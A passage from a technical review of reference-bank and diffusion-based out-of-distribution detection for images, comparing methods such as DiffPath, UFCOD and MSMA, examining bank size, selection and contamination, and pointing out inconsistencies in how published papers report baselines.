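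The CelebA generator's lead on the whole benchmark also comes from the pairs that include faces. On the six pairs without CelebA, it did about as well as the CIFAR-10 generator. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that faces are the best training data for detecting other kinds of outliers. The ImageNet generator is a cleaner test of transfer because its training images came from none of the five test datasets, and it still averaged 0.850. However, it worked at a higher resolution than the other generators, so the comparison between training sources isn't perfectly controlled.

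In the row for random weights, individual results range from 0.31 to 0.69, so the untrained network's statistics do carry some information, although the paper treats their average of 0.501 as random guessing. The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and CelebA vs CIFAR-10 sum to 1.003, and the other two pairs of swapped tests have the same sum. A fixed score would give a sum of 1, so fitting a density to each in-distribution set apparently made almost no difference to the ranking. With the CelebA generator, by contrast, the AUROCs for the two tests between CIFAR-10 and CelebA sum to 1.895.

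No choice of training data solved near-OOD detection. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the four trained generators scored between 0.579 and 0.604. In another test with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and two near-OOD datasets, the ImageNet generator averaged 0.607, compared with 0.907 for nearest neighbours on a classifier's features. The same generator did better when the in-distribution set was TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, averaging 0.845 and outperforming all four classifier-based detectors in the comparison. Heng and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn the fine details that distinguish categories, while generators learn the overall distribution.

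### Detection with about 100 reference images

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, simplify this approach and use a much smaller bank. Their method, UFCOD, uses one diffusion model trained on CelebA and between 80 and 150 reference images per in-distribution set, which they choose to cover the range of the data. It mixes each image with noise at ten levels and reduces the network's predictions to two numbers:

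path energy = Σₜ ‖εₜ‖²

dynamics energy = Σₜ ‖εₜ₊₁ − εₜ‖²

Path energy measures the total size of the predictions, and dynamics energy measures how much they change from one noise level to the next. If a new image is at distances d₁, …, d_m from the m reference images in this two-dimensional space, its score is

S = −T log Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/T), with T = 0.5.

This is a softened version of the nearest-neighbour distance that also counts other close neighbours. An image with one reference at distance 1 and another at distance 3 scores 0.99. If both references are at distance 1, the score falls to 0.65, because two close examples are better evidence that the image is normal. UFCOD then rescales the scores for each bank so that users can apply the same threshold to every bank. This rescaling does not change the AUROC.

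UFCOD's average AUROC over the same 12 pairs was 0.937, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath with a CelebA generator. All of that lead came from the pairs that include CelebA, where UFCOD averaged 0.99 and DiffPath 0.98. On the six pairs without CelebA, both methods averaged 0.883. UFCOD matches DiffPath on those pairs with far fewer reference images, but it doesn't transfer any better to data unrelated to its training source. Near-OOD detection again failed, with an AUROC of 0.547 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

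Some of the results in the text of *Geometry over Density* differ from those in its main table:

| Test | AUROC in the main table | AUROC in the text |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.883 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.547 in three passages, 0.774 in another |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.951 | 0.881 |

The text also reports that UFCOD was best on seven of the 12 pairs, while the table shows five wins and a tie. The discrepancy on CIFAR-10 vs Textures affects whether UFCOD beats DiffPath, because DiffPath's 0.923 is below 0.954 but above 0.883. The table's entries are probably more reliable, since they agree with its average of 0.937.

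Li and colleagues argue that comparing positions in a feature space transfers better than estimating a density, and support this with a test on four pairs using the same diffusion model. With the same six features, a Gaussian mixture averaged 0.839, nearest neighbours 0.837 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.845. UFCOD averaged 0.869, but it used two features instead of six, so the gain may have come from the features. The division between the two kinds of method is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues count the Mahalanobis distance as geometric although it ranks inputs the same way as the density of a single Gaussian.

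A separate experiment makes the choice of features look more important. Averaged over the tests with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as in-distribution sets, the two energies scored 0.908, the full set of six features 0.874, the first-power features 0.606, and the third-power features 0.655. Li and colleagues also justify using squares with a proof that they give the most efficient estimate of the variance of zero-mean Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that outliers differ from in-distribution inputs only in having a larger variance, so it does not apply to outliers that differ in another way, such as the photographic negatives that DiffPath's squared statistic could not detect.

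### Do unfamiliar images have higher energy?

Li and colleagues argue that UFCOD works because a diffusion model makes unreliable predictions for inputs unlike its training data. These predictions should be larger and change more erratically, which would raise both energies.

This explanation applies to absolute detection, because it concerns distance from the training data, but UFCOD is a relative detector. In CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the explanation implies that the outliers (faces) should have lower energy than the in-distribution images. In SVHN vs CIFAR-10, both datasets are unfamiliar to the model, so the explanation doesn't imply that the outliers will have higher energy.

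The energies that Li and colleagues list for the three in-distribution datasets do not fit the explanation either:

| Dataset | Mean path energy | Standard deviation | Mean dynamics energy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (the model's training source) | 5.62 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 | 1.82 | 2.15 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 3.87 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 0.67 |

CelebA has the highest energies, although it should have the lowest. Li and colleagues do not comment on this. They cite the table as confirmation that outliers have higher energy, but the table labels all three datasets as in-distribution and has no rows for outliers.

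This reading of the table depends on how the energies were scaled, which the paper doesn't explain. A noise prediction for a 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so sums of their squares over ten noise levels should normally run into the thousands. The listed energies are all below 6. Multiplying every energy by the same factor would preserve the order of the means, but scaling each dataset separately might not.

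The spreads are also hard to reconcile with the detection results. If path energies were roughly Gaussian, a random face would have a higher path energy than a random CIFAR-10 image only about 68% of the time, yet UFCOD's AUROC on CelebA vs CIFAR-10 is 0.995. The near-perfect separation would have to come from how the two energies vary together, or the table may describe something other than the features used for detection.

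Even with a perfect model, unfamiliar data can have lower energy than the training data if they vary less. In the one-dimensional example used for DiffPath, path energy increases with the average of x², which is 1 for the training data but only 1/4 for data with mean 0 and variance 1/4. Nalisnick and colleagues also attribute SVHN's high likelihoods to its lower variance.

None of this affects the AUROCs, because a detector with a bank only needs outliers to have energies that are unusual for the bank, even if they aren't higher.

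### A suspicious near-OOD result

*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of DiffPath that appears to solve the near-OOD problem. This version replaces the noise prediction with its error, the difference between the predicted and the true noise, and gives more weight to parts of the image where the accumulated predictions look less like the original picture. It is "zero-shot" in that the generator needs no retraining, but it still has a reference bank, because it fits a Gaussian mixture to validation images from each in-distribution set.

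With a generator trained on CelebA, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 was 0.994, compared with 0.590 for the original DiffPath. With a generator trained on ImageNet, it was 0.001, an equally sharp separation in the wrong direction. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 look so alike that differences in their categories are unlikely to explain both results. It is more likely that the experiment processed the two sets of files differently, although the paper gives no direct evidence of this.

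Two other results support this. On this pair, the prediction errors alone scored 0.527 and the weighting alone scored 0.589, so the near-perfect separation appeared only when the method combined them. With CelebA as the in-distribution set, the combined method scored 0.911 against CIFAR-10 but 0.798 against CIFAR-100, while the original DiffPath scored 0.998 against both.

The method's overall lead over DiffPath depends on one pair, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues report an average of 0.949 for the new method and 0.931 for DiffPath, though the 12 results they list for the new method average 0.946. Without that pair, the new method averages 0.942 and DiffPath 0.962. The experiment confirms that training data matter, since replacing CelebA with ImageNet lowered the new method's average to 0.760.

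### Medical images

Heng and colleagues acknowledged that photographs may be poor training data for a detector of medical anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a similar method that takes five steps along the path and fits a density to in-distribution validation images. In one task, the in-distribution set contained some types of blood cell from the BloodMNIST dataset, and the outliers were other types from the same dataset.

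| Generator's training data | AUROC on blood cells |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.597 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 0.886 |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 0.896 |
| Several colour medical datasets combined | 0.775 |

The generator trained on tissue slides did slightly better than the matched one, probably in part because it had more data, about 90,000 images from PathMNIST. Generators trained on subsets of the blood-cell images needed about 10,000 images to approach its performance. For a hospital with only a few hundred normal images, using a generator from a related field may therefore work better than training one.

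More varied training data did not help, and combining the colour datasets lowered the AUROC to 0.775. The pattern was similar for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a generator trained on ImageNet scored 0.456, one trained on a combination of greyscale medical datasets scored 0.597, and one trained on a single large medical dataset scored 0.868. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues suggest that mixing dissimilar datasets blurs the differences in path shape that reveal subtle anomalies, but they did not test this explanation directly.

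The advantage of a shared generator also depended on the kind of outlier. Across six medical datasets, when the outliers were unfamiliar classes from the same dataset, generators from a single large medical dataset averaged 0.833, compared with 0.778 for generators retrained on each in-distribution set. When the outliers came from other datasets, the retrained generators did better, averaging 0.983 compared with 0.937.

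### How pretraining affects vision encoders

Encoders that were not trained to generate images also differ in the changes they can detect. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) compared three frozen encoders, using CIFAR-10 as the reference data for each. A small diffusion model estimated the density of the CIFAR-10 features, and images whose features had low density counted as outliers. The table gives the results with standardised features. CIFAR-10-C is CIFAR-10 with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

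| AUROC, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 was best at recognising new categories and almost unable to recognise corruptions, while ResNet-50 was the reverse. The encoders differ in architecture and training objective as well as training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that the same reference images can produce very different detectors. Which encoder is preferable depends on whether the user wants to flag covariate shift. If a blurred photo of a dog should count as normal, DINOv2's score of 0.568 on corruptions is a good result.

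Bhuyan also looked for ways to predict these strengths without any outliers. One test adds blur and noise to CIFAR-10 images and measures how much their average log-density falls. The fall was 4,171 for ResNet-50, 282 for CLIP and 81 for DINOv2, and their AUROCs on CIFAR-10-C follow the same order. The two rankings still matched exactly when Bhuyan included versions without standardised features, although that makes only six detectors from three encoders.

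Bhuyan combines all three encoders in one detector. It converts each encoder's density into a p-value, the share of in-distribution images whose density is as low or lower, and flags an image if the smallest p-value is below a threshold. The AUROC was at least 0.94 on SVHN, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10-C and a set of textures. At a given threshold, the combined detector catches every outlier that any single encoder would catch, but it also raises more false alarms. If three independent tests each flag 5% of normal images, together they flag about 14%. Keeping the total at 5% requires a threshold of about 1.7%, which misses some outliers that a single encoder would catch at 5%.

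Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, studied pretraining in 296 versions of the vision transformer, a common type of image network. All of them finished training on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which also served as the in-distribution set. Some had started with ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and others with the image-text pairs used for CLIP. One set of outliers was NINCO, which contains photographs checked by hand to exclude ImageNet categories. Another consisted of artificial noise patterns that any detector should easily identify.

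The Mahalanobis distance with ImageNet-21k pretraining gave the best results on NINCO, with an FPR95 below 30%. With CLIP pretraining, feature-based detectors often had an FPR95 above 90%, and detectors based on the classifier's outputs worked better. Müller and Hein suspect that CLIP's training objective, which compares the angles between feature vectors, arranges the features in a way that suits the Mahalanobis distance poorly. CLIP features worked well with the other scoring rules used by Bhuyan and by Vojíř and colleagues, so the best pretraining data probably depend on the detector.

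Some of the detectors that did well on NINCO failed on the artificial noise. Among the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, most of those fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01 had a Mahalanobis FPR95 close to 0% on the noise, while those fine-tuned with a rate of 0.03 all had one of at least 30%. This difference did not show in the networks' ImageNet accuracy, so a developer who chose the more accurate classifier could get a much worse detector.

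Müller and Hein also tested the ImageNet-21k networks before the final training on the 1,000 in-distribution categories. The best reached an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, but they accepted 40% to 90% of the artificial noise as in-distribution. The NINCO result is consistent with Xiao, Yan and Amit's claim that a general encoder can be useful without training on the in-distribution data, but the final training still improved the Mahalanobis detector in every case.

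### Encoders trained on a single domain

Training on the in-distribution data can make an encoder worse at separating unfamiliar kinds of image from familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in classifiers trained on a single domain, such as satellite pictures, tissue slides or food photographs. Every picture in a satellite dataset shows the ground from above. Features that set satellite pictures apart from other images don't help the classifier distinguish forests from roads, so training tends to suppress them. A picture of a face can then have features similar to those of a satellite picture, even when the reference bank contains the classifier's own training data.

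The researchers measured the loss with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. If λ̂ⱼ is the share of the total variance in direction j,

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ λ̂ⱼ log λ̂ⱼ).

The effective rank is 10 when variance is spread equally over ten directions. The networks had 2,048 features, but on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. For a dataset of satellite pictures it was only about 8. The two exceptions, the rock and rubbish datasets, have very varied pictures within each class, and their networks kept many more directions.

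The suppressed directions contribute little to a nearest-neighbour distance. If the average squared length of the features in those directions is at most τ² for both normal inputs and outliers, ignoring them changes the squared distance between two inputs by at most 4τ² on average. The Mahalanobis distance can in principle compensate, because it adjusts for the variance in each direction, but engineers often add a small constant to the variances for numerical stability, which limits the correction. In the earlier example of a shrunken feature, a deviation of 0.3 with a variance of 0.01 gave a squared distance of 9. Adding 0.1 to the variance would reduce that to 0.8.

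Some of the lost information can still be measured. In nearly all the tests, a larger share of the feature vector's length lay in the suppressed directions for outliers than for normal inputs. The usual detectors gave those directions too little weight, and their FPR95 could exceed 50% even for images from a completely different domain.

DINOv2, which was trained on many domains, had the opposite weakness. Its average FPR95 was 1.09% for images from other domains but 81.21% for unfamiliar classes from the same domain. Fine-tuning it on a single domain did not combine the two strengths, because the effective rank fell and FPR95 tended to rise as training went on. This problem may not have appeared in Müller and Hein's ImageNet experiments because ImageNet's classes cover many visual domains, so a classifier needs domain features to tell them apart.

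Yang, Kar and colleagues propose using DINOv2 as a teacher while training the single-domain classifier. They remove the directions that separate the classes from DINOv2's features and train the classifier to predict what remains, alongside its usual task. DINOv2 is used only during training, so the detector needs no extra compute to run. With ResNet-50 classifiers, this lowered the average FPR95 for images from other domains by 12.9 percentage points with nearest neighbours and 11.6 with the Mahalanobis distance. Detection of new classes within the domain stayed the same or improved slightly.

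## How much do the size and contents of the bank change the result?

A larger bank makes a detector's scores steadier, but with diminishing returns. The choice of examples can matter much more. In one test on photographs of steel, replacing 0.5% of the bank with defective examples cut the detector's average precision by a quarter, with the encoder and bank size unchanged.

### How steady is a score?

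A bank is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give slightly different scores. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measure this variation by building 200 new banks from the original. They draw examples at random with replacement within each class, so each class keeps its size but some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A query's verdict instability is the standard deviation of its score across these banks.

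Their detector scores a query by its distance from the nearest class mean, plus a penalty, usually zero, for being unusually close to the centre of the whole bank. Suppose the class has n examples with covariance matrix Σ, and the query lies in direction u from the class mean, where u has length 1. From one bank to another, the class mean varies with covariance Σ/n. Only movement along u matters much. If the query is 6 from the mean and the mean moves 0.1 sideways, the distance becomes 6.0008, but if the mean moves 0.1 toward the query, the distance becomes 5.9. The variance of the movement along u is uᵀΣu/n, so

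instability ≈ σ(u)/√n, where σ(u)² = uᵀΣu.

Here σ(u) is the spread of the class in the query's direction. Suppose a class has 100 examples centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 in the first feature and 1 in the second. Queries at (6, 0) and (0, 6) both score 6, but their instabilities are 4/10 = 0.4 and 1/10 = 0.1. If the threshold is 5.8 and scores vary roughly as a Gaussian, a new bank would reverse the decision on the first query about 31% of the time and on the second about 2% of the time. With 400 examples, both instabilities would halve, and the first query's reversal rate would fall to 16%.

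The formula, which includes a term for the penalty, has no fitted parameters but predicts the measured instability well. R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, ranged from 0.82 on CIFAR-100 to 0.97 on a three-class version of DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion photographs. Part of the remaining error occurs because a new bank can change which class mean is nearest. Allowing for this raised R² on CIFAR-100 to 0.92.

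The full DermaMNIST set tests the effect of n, the number of reference images per class, because its seven classes have between 80 and 4,693 images. If all classes had equal spread, the rarest should be about 7.7 times as unstable as the most common. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276. Rare lesions may also look different from common ones, so Lee and Kang ran a second test on ImageNet, fitting the same classes with 400 examples and then with 50. The formula predicts that instability will rise by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.83, and the median rise was 2.73. The formula becomes less accurate for classes with fewer than about 30 examples.

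### High scores are often the steadiest

Lee and Kang found that, for nine of 11 common out-of-distribution scores, higher values tended to go with lower instability in the verdict on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The nine include nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and the highest class probability. The two exceptions measure how spread out the bank is near the query.

This happens because, in the encoder's features, normal images differ from their class mean mostly in directions where the class varies a lot, while distant outliers also differ in directions where it hardly varies. In the example above, the query at (0, 6) is six standard deviations from the mean and the query at (6, 0) is only one and a half, so the query at (0, 6) is the clearer outlier, and its score is also steadier.

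Lee and Kang then considered a user who sets aside the highest-scoring queries and keeps the rest. The table compares the average instability of the remaining queries with the average when queries are set aside at random. The results are averaged over policies that set aside up to half of the queries. Energy is a score computed from all of a classifier's raw outputs.

| Score used to set queries aside | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | DermaMNIST, three classes |
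|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |
| Highest class probability | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Spread of distances within the class | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |

Positive numbers are worse than random. The two classifier-based scores change sign on DermaMNIST because a classifier's outputs partly reflect how common each class is, and common classes have steadier means. A larger bank lowers the instability of all queries but does not change whether each score is better or worse than random.

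A steady verdict can be right or wrong, so these results don't show that Mahalanobis distance is bad at finding outliers. They also cover the instability of only one simple detector, not each of the 11 scores. To avoid reversals, a user could set aside queries that are close to the threshold relative to their instability, which is a different group from the queries with the highest scores.

### Which examples to keep

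Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the images in a small bank for UFCOD, their diffusion-based detector, which uses about 100 reference images. Facility location chooses images that minimise the average distance from an in-distribution image to its nearest reference. K-center greedy repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen, which keeps the largest such distance small.

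| AUROC, by in-distribution set | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.792 | 0.944 | 0.868 |
| Facility location | 0.803 | 0.953 | 0.878 |
| K-center greedy | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.806 |

Random selection came within one point of facility location. K-center greedy was the best on CIFAR-10 by a small margin, so its poor average comes entirely from SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to its tendency to select images at the edge of the data, which represent the rest poorly.

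A one-dimensional example shows how this does harm. Suppose 1,000 normal images are spread evenly between 0 and 10, one unusual normal image is at 20, and the bank has room for two. Facility location picks images near 2.5 and 7.5, because one distant image hardly affects the average. K-center greedy, starting from 5, picks the image at 20. An outlier at 19 is then 1 from the bank, while a normal image at 0 is 5 from it, so the detector ranks the outlier as more normal. With the facility-location bank, the distances are 11.5 and 2.5, so the detector ranks the two images correctly. However, it would probably flag another normal image at 20.

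UFCOD improved quickly as the bank grew from 10 to 100 images and then levelled off. With 100 images, it reached 97% of the performance it achieved using all the data.

### Extreme features in a full bank

Keeping every example doesn't avoid the problem, because the unusual ones are still in the bank. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the most extreme values in a bank of ImageNet training features were closer, on average, to those of near-OOD images than to those of normal test images. To correct this, they clip each stored feature. They set a limit at a chosen percentile of the feature's distances from its mean, and move any value beyond the limit back to it. In the example above, a limit of 10 would move the stored image from 20 to 10, so the outlier at 19 would be 9 from the bank instead of 1.

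Clipping reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour detector by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. For NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with a classifier-based score, the average FPR95 over five outlier datasets fell from 27.9% to 25.3%. Clipping too strictly removes useful variation and makes detection worse. Liu and colleagues count iNaturalist as near-OOD, but OpenOOD v1.5 puts it in the easier far-OOD group, so the iNaturalist result is weaker evidence of a gain on near-OOD data.

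### Contaminated banks

An abnormal example in the bank does more damage than an unusual but normal one. In factory inspection, for example, the detector divides photographs of defect-free products into small patches, stores the patches' features in the bank, and flags new patches whose features are far from all the stored ones. If a photograph of a defective product is included by mistake, the detector may store the defect as normal and then miss similar defects.

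In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) tested this by adding photographs of defective products until they made up 5% of the training images. They then kept 1% of all patches as the bank and measured how over-represented the defective patches were in it. A value of 1 means defective patches make up the same share of the bank as of all patches.

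| How the patches are chosen | Over-representation of defects |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.99–1.02 |
| Central examples (medoids) | 1.05–1.44 |
| Farthest-first within each image | 2.55–3.42 |
| Farthest-first across all images | 16.41–43.57 |

Farthest-first selection is the same idea as K-center greedy, and PatchCore, a well-known inspection method, builds its bank with a version of it. The rule picks a disproportionate share of defective patches because they are rare and unlike everything else. In the worst case, a bank holding only 1% of the patches contained about 44% of all the defective ones.

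Even a small number of defects in the bank can seriously weaken a nearest-neighbour detector, because one stored defect makes every similar defect look normal. Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026), in *When More References Hurt*, started with a clean bank of 51,200 patches from photographs of steel strips and replaced some of them with defective ones. They measured average precision, which is high when the highest-scoring patches are mostly defective. Replacing 256 patches, or 0.5%, lowered it from 0.103 to 0.076. Replacing 20% lowered it to 0.059, so most of that drop came from the first 0.5%.

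They also considered a factory with two trusted images and eight unchecked ones. About 9.5% of the patches in the unchecked images contained defects. Their filter discarded the 20% of unchecked patches farthest from the trusted ones, removing 78% of the defective patches and 14% of the normal ones.

| Average precision | Development data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Two trusted images | 0.102 | 0.098 |
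| Two trusted and eight unchecked images | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| The same ten images, after filtering | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| The same ten images, with every defect removed | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| Eight trusted images | 0.103 | 0.141 |

Adding unchecked images without a filter was worse than not adding them. The filter did slightly better than using the true labels to remove every defect, perhaps because the filter also discards unusual normal patches. That would fit the findings of Liu and colleagues. But the held-out averages for those two rows come from only five runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Checking more images was clearly the best option on the held-out data, though it made almost no difference on the development data.

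Chae and colleagues clean the bank without any trusted images. They score each training image by how well patches from other images can reproduce its patches, then take patches only from the better-scoring half, keeping the bank the same size. This reduced the share of defective patches from between 4% and 9% to almost zero. Average precision rose in all 12 comparisons, with mean gains of 0.4 to 4.3 points across the four combinations of dataset and detector. But precision rose in only 89 of 162 tests on individual product categories.

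Allowing 80% of the images to supply patches, instead of 50%, improved the result in all 12 comparisons, even though it let more defects into the bank in 11 of them. Chae and colleagues report that increasing the number of normal sources did not reproduce the gain, so a wider range of normal images does not seem to explain it. All these banks were very clean, with average contamination below 0.05% even at the 80% setting. The result is therefore a reason not to discard too many images to remove the last traces of contamination, but it doesn't suggest that contamination is harmless.

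### Normal data from several conditions

A bank can contain no faulty examples and still represent some normal conditions poorly. In anomalous sound detection, a system learns to detect faults from recordings of healthy machines. Most of these recordings may come from one common condition, such as the machine's usual speed, and only a few from others. In *Relative Mismatch*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a generative model on features of the healthy recordings and use its prediction error as the anomaly score. The model learns the rare conditions less well, so healthy machines in those conditions get higher scores.

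Their correction, local-reference calibration, finds the healthy training recording nearest to the query and subtracts that recording's score from the query's. Suppose healthy machines score about 2 in the common condition and 5 in a rare one, while a faulty machine in the common condition scores 4. The raw scores rank the healthy machine in the rare condition as more suspicious than the faulty one. After the correction, the faulty machine scores 4 − 2 = 2 and the healthy one 5 − 5 = 0.

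The correction narrowed the gap between conditions but improved detection only slightly. The average official score over six annual datasets from DCASE, a machine-listening challenge, rose from 70.53 to 71.01. The best nearest-neighbour method averaged 70.79 and scored higher on the three most recent datasets. Using one neighbour worked better than averaging over several, probably because more distant neighbours often come from other conditions. The method also needs at least a few recordings from each rare condition; otherwise the nearest neighbour provides the wrong correction.

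### Blurred and restyled images

Evaluators also choose whether to count altered versions of normal images as in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues do so in full-spectrum evaluation, which adds corrupted, restyled and re-collected images to the usual ImageNet test set. The restyled images are drawings, paintings and other renditions from ImageNet-R. The outlier datasets and the classifier stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from counting the added images as in-distribution.

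For the highest class probability, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD data. MOS, a method that groups the categories, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. AUROC on a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by size, and the added pictures make up about half of the new A. The fall from 0.760 to 0.608 therefore implies an AUROC slightly below 0.5 for the added pictures alone, so the detector tended to give them slightly more OOD-like scores than actual near-OOD images. *Relative Scoring for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests 20 methods and reports the same reversal for many of them.

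Other researchers label the same pictures the opposite way. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses ImageNet-R as an outlier dataset, so flagging a painting of a dog counts as correct in that test but as an error in the full-spectrum one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person would still call the painting a dog, and that flagging it stops the classifier from using what it has learned. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag such changes because they can make a network unreliable. Both arguments have some force, because the ImageNet classifier got only about a third of the altered pictures right, which is still far better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Adding those pictures lowered its overall accuracy from 76% to 54%.

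Some scores work better than others on altered pictures. The Aalborg thesis uses a nearest-neighbour score that compares a query with both its predicted class and the training data as a whole. This score improves near-OOD AUROC by about ten points in the full-spectrum test but does somewhat worse in the standard test. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that ASH, which prunes and rescales a classifier's features before scoring, does best among methods of its kind.

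A user with a replaceable bank can also add altered examples to it, which the full-spectrum test does not do. Suppose that an encoder gives sharp dogs a feature value near 0, foxes 3 and blurred dogs 5. With only sharp dogs in the bank, any threshold that accepts blurred dogs also accepts foxes. If the user adds blurred dogs to the bank, their distance from it falls to about 0 while that of foxes is 2, so a threshold of 1 separates the two groups. But if blurred foxes have a value of 5.5, their distance from the bank falls from 5.5 to 0.5, and the detector accepts them too.

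## How should detectors with different reference data be compared?

A fair comparison uses the same encoder, image processing and test labels for every detector, and the same reference bank for every detector that can use one. Published comparisons often don't do this, and the effect can be very large. On the same 12 pairs of datasets, the detector MSMA averages an AUROC of 0.945 in one paper and 0.483 in another.

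### One detector, two results

The lower figure comes from Li and colleagues, who compare eight other methods with UFCOD, their own detector, which uses a bank of about 100 images. Their main table lists these baselines as trained on CIFAR-10, even for tests where SVHN or CelebA is the in-distribution set. Besides DiffPath and plain likelihood, the baselines include LMD, DDPM-OOD and MSMA. LMD and DDPM-OOD use reconstruction error. LMD hides part of the image before the generator restores it, while DDPM-OOD adds noise. MSMA measures the size of the generator's noise predictions at several noise levels. In its usual form, it then fits a density to these sizes for a bank of in-distribution images.

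| AUROC in the main table | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.046 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| LMD | 0.046 | 0.961 | 1.007 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.085 | 0.897 | 0.982 |
| MSMA | 0.611 | 0.374 | 0.985 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.939 | 1.849 |
| UFCOD | 0.951 | 0.973 | 1.924 |

The first four sums are very close to 1, as the swap identity requires for a fixed score. Li and colleagues report two more tables, with baselines trained on SVHN and on CelebA. Excluding DiffPath, all 63 such sums in the three tables lie between 0.965 and 1.035. DiffPath and UFCOD avoid this limit because they use a new bank for each in-distribution set.

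A fixed score can't average more than 0.75 on these 12 pairs, as the earlier discussion of swaps showed. Seven of the eight baselines use fixed scores, so they couldn't have matched UFCOD's average of 0.937, however good their models were.

Li and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that the baselines are brittle. Their example is DoS, a method designed to flag images whose statistics are unusual in either direction. They contrast its 0.955 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 with its 0.040 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and attribute the first result to a model trained on SVHN. According to their tables, both results come from the model trained on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on SVHN reached 0.999. The drop from 0.955 to 0.040 is what happens to any fixed score when the two datasets swap roles.

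The DiffPath row is identical in all three tables and matches the results that Heng and colleagues report for a generator trained on CelebA. The main table should instead use DiffPath's average with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which is 0.853. This is still far above LMD's 0.594, the best average among the seven fixed-score baselines.

### Matching the training data

The higher figure for MSMA comes from Heng and colleagues, who trained a separate generator for each in-distribution set. We can imitate this using the three tables in *Geometry over Density*. For CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, the middle column below takes each dataset's tests from the table for models trained on that dataset.

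| Average AUROC over 12 pairs | Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 model throughout | Li and colleagues, matched results only | Heng and colleagues, one model per in-distribution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.706 | 0.689 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.532 | 0.639 | 0.746 |
| LMD | 0.594 | 0.653 | 0.865 |
| MSMA | 0.483 | 0.399 | 0.945 |

Matching the training data removes the papers' disagreement about likelihood, but only a small part of their disagreement about LMD. The two papers report 0.046 and 0.992 for LMD on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, although both used a model trained on CIFAR-10, so they must have implemented the method differently.

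MSMA gets worse when the training data match. Judging by their scores, Li and colleagues seem to have left out the step that fits a density to the bank. With a model trained on SVHN, their MSMA scored 0.123 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, so it ranked most CIFAR-10 images as more normal than SVHN's house numbers. A density fitted to house numbers should rarely do that. A simple sign error wouldn't explain the gap, because reversing every score would raise the matched average only to 0.601.

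In a third paper, Rouzoumka and colleagues tested this more directly by running MSMA with one CIFAR-10 generator for all 12 pairs, but fitting its density to each in-distribution set. Its AUROC averaged 0.792, and its AUROCs on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and the reverse summed to 1.562. Sharing a generator probably lowers MSMA's accuracy somewhat from the 0.945 it reached with separate generators, but most of the fall to 0.483 seems to come from the missing bank.

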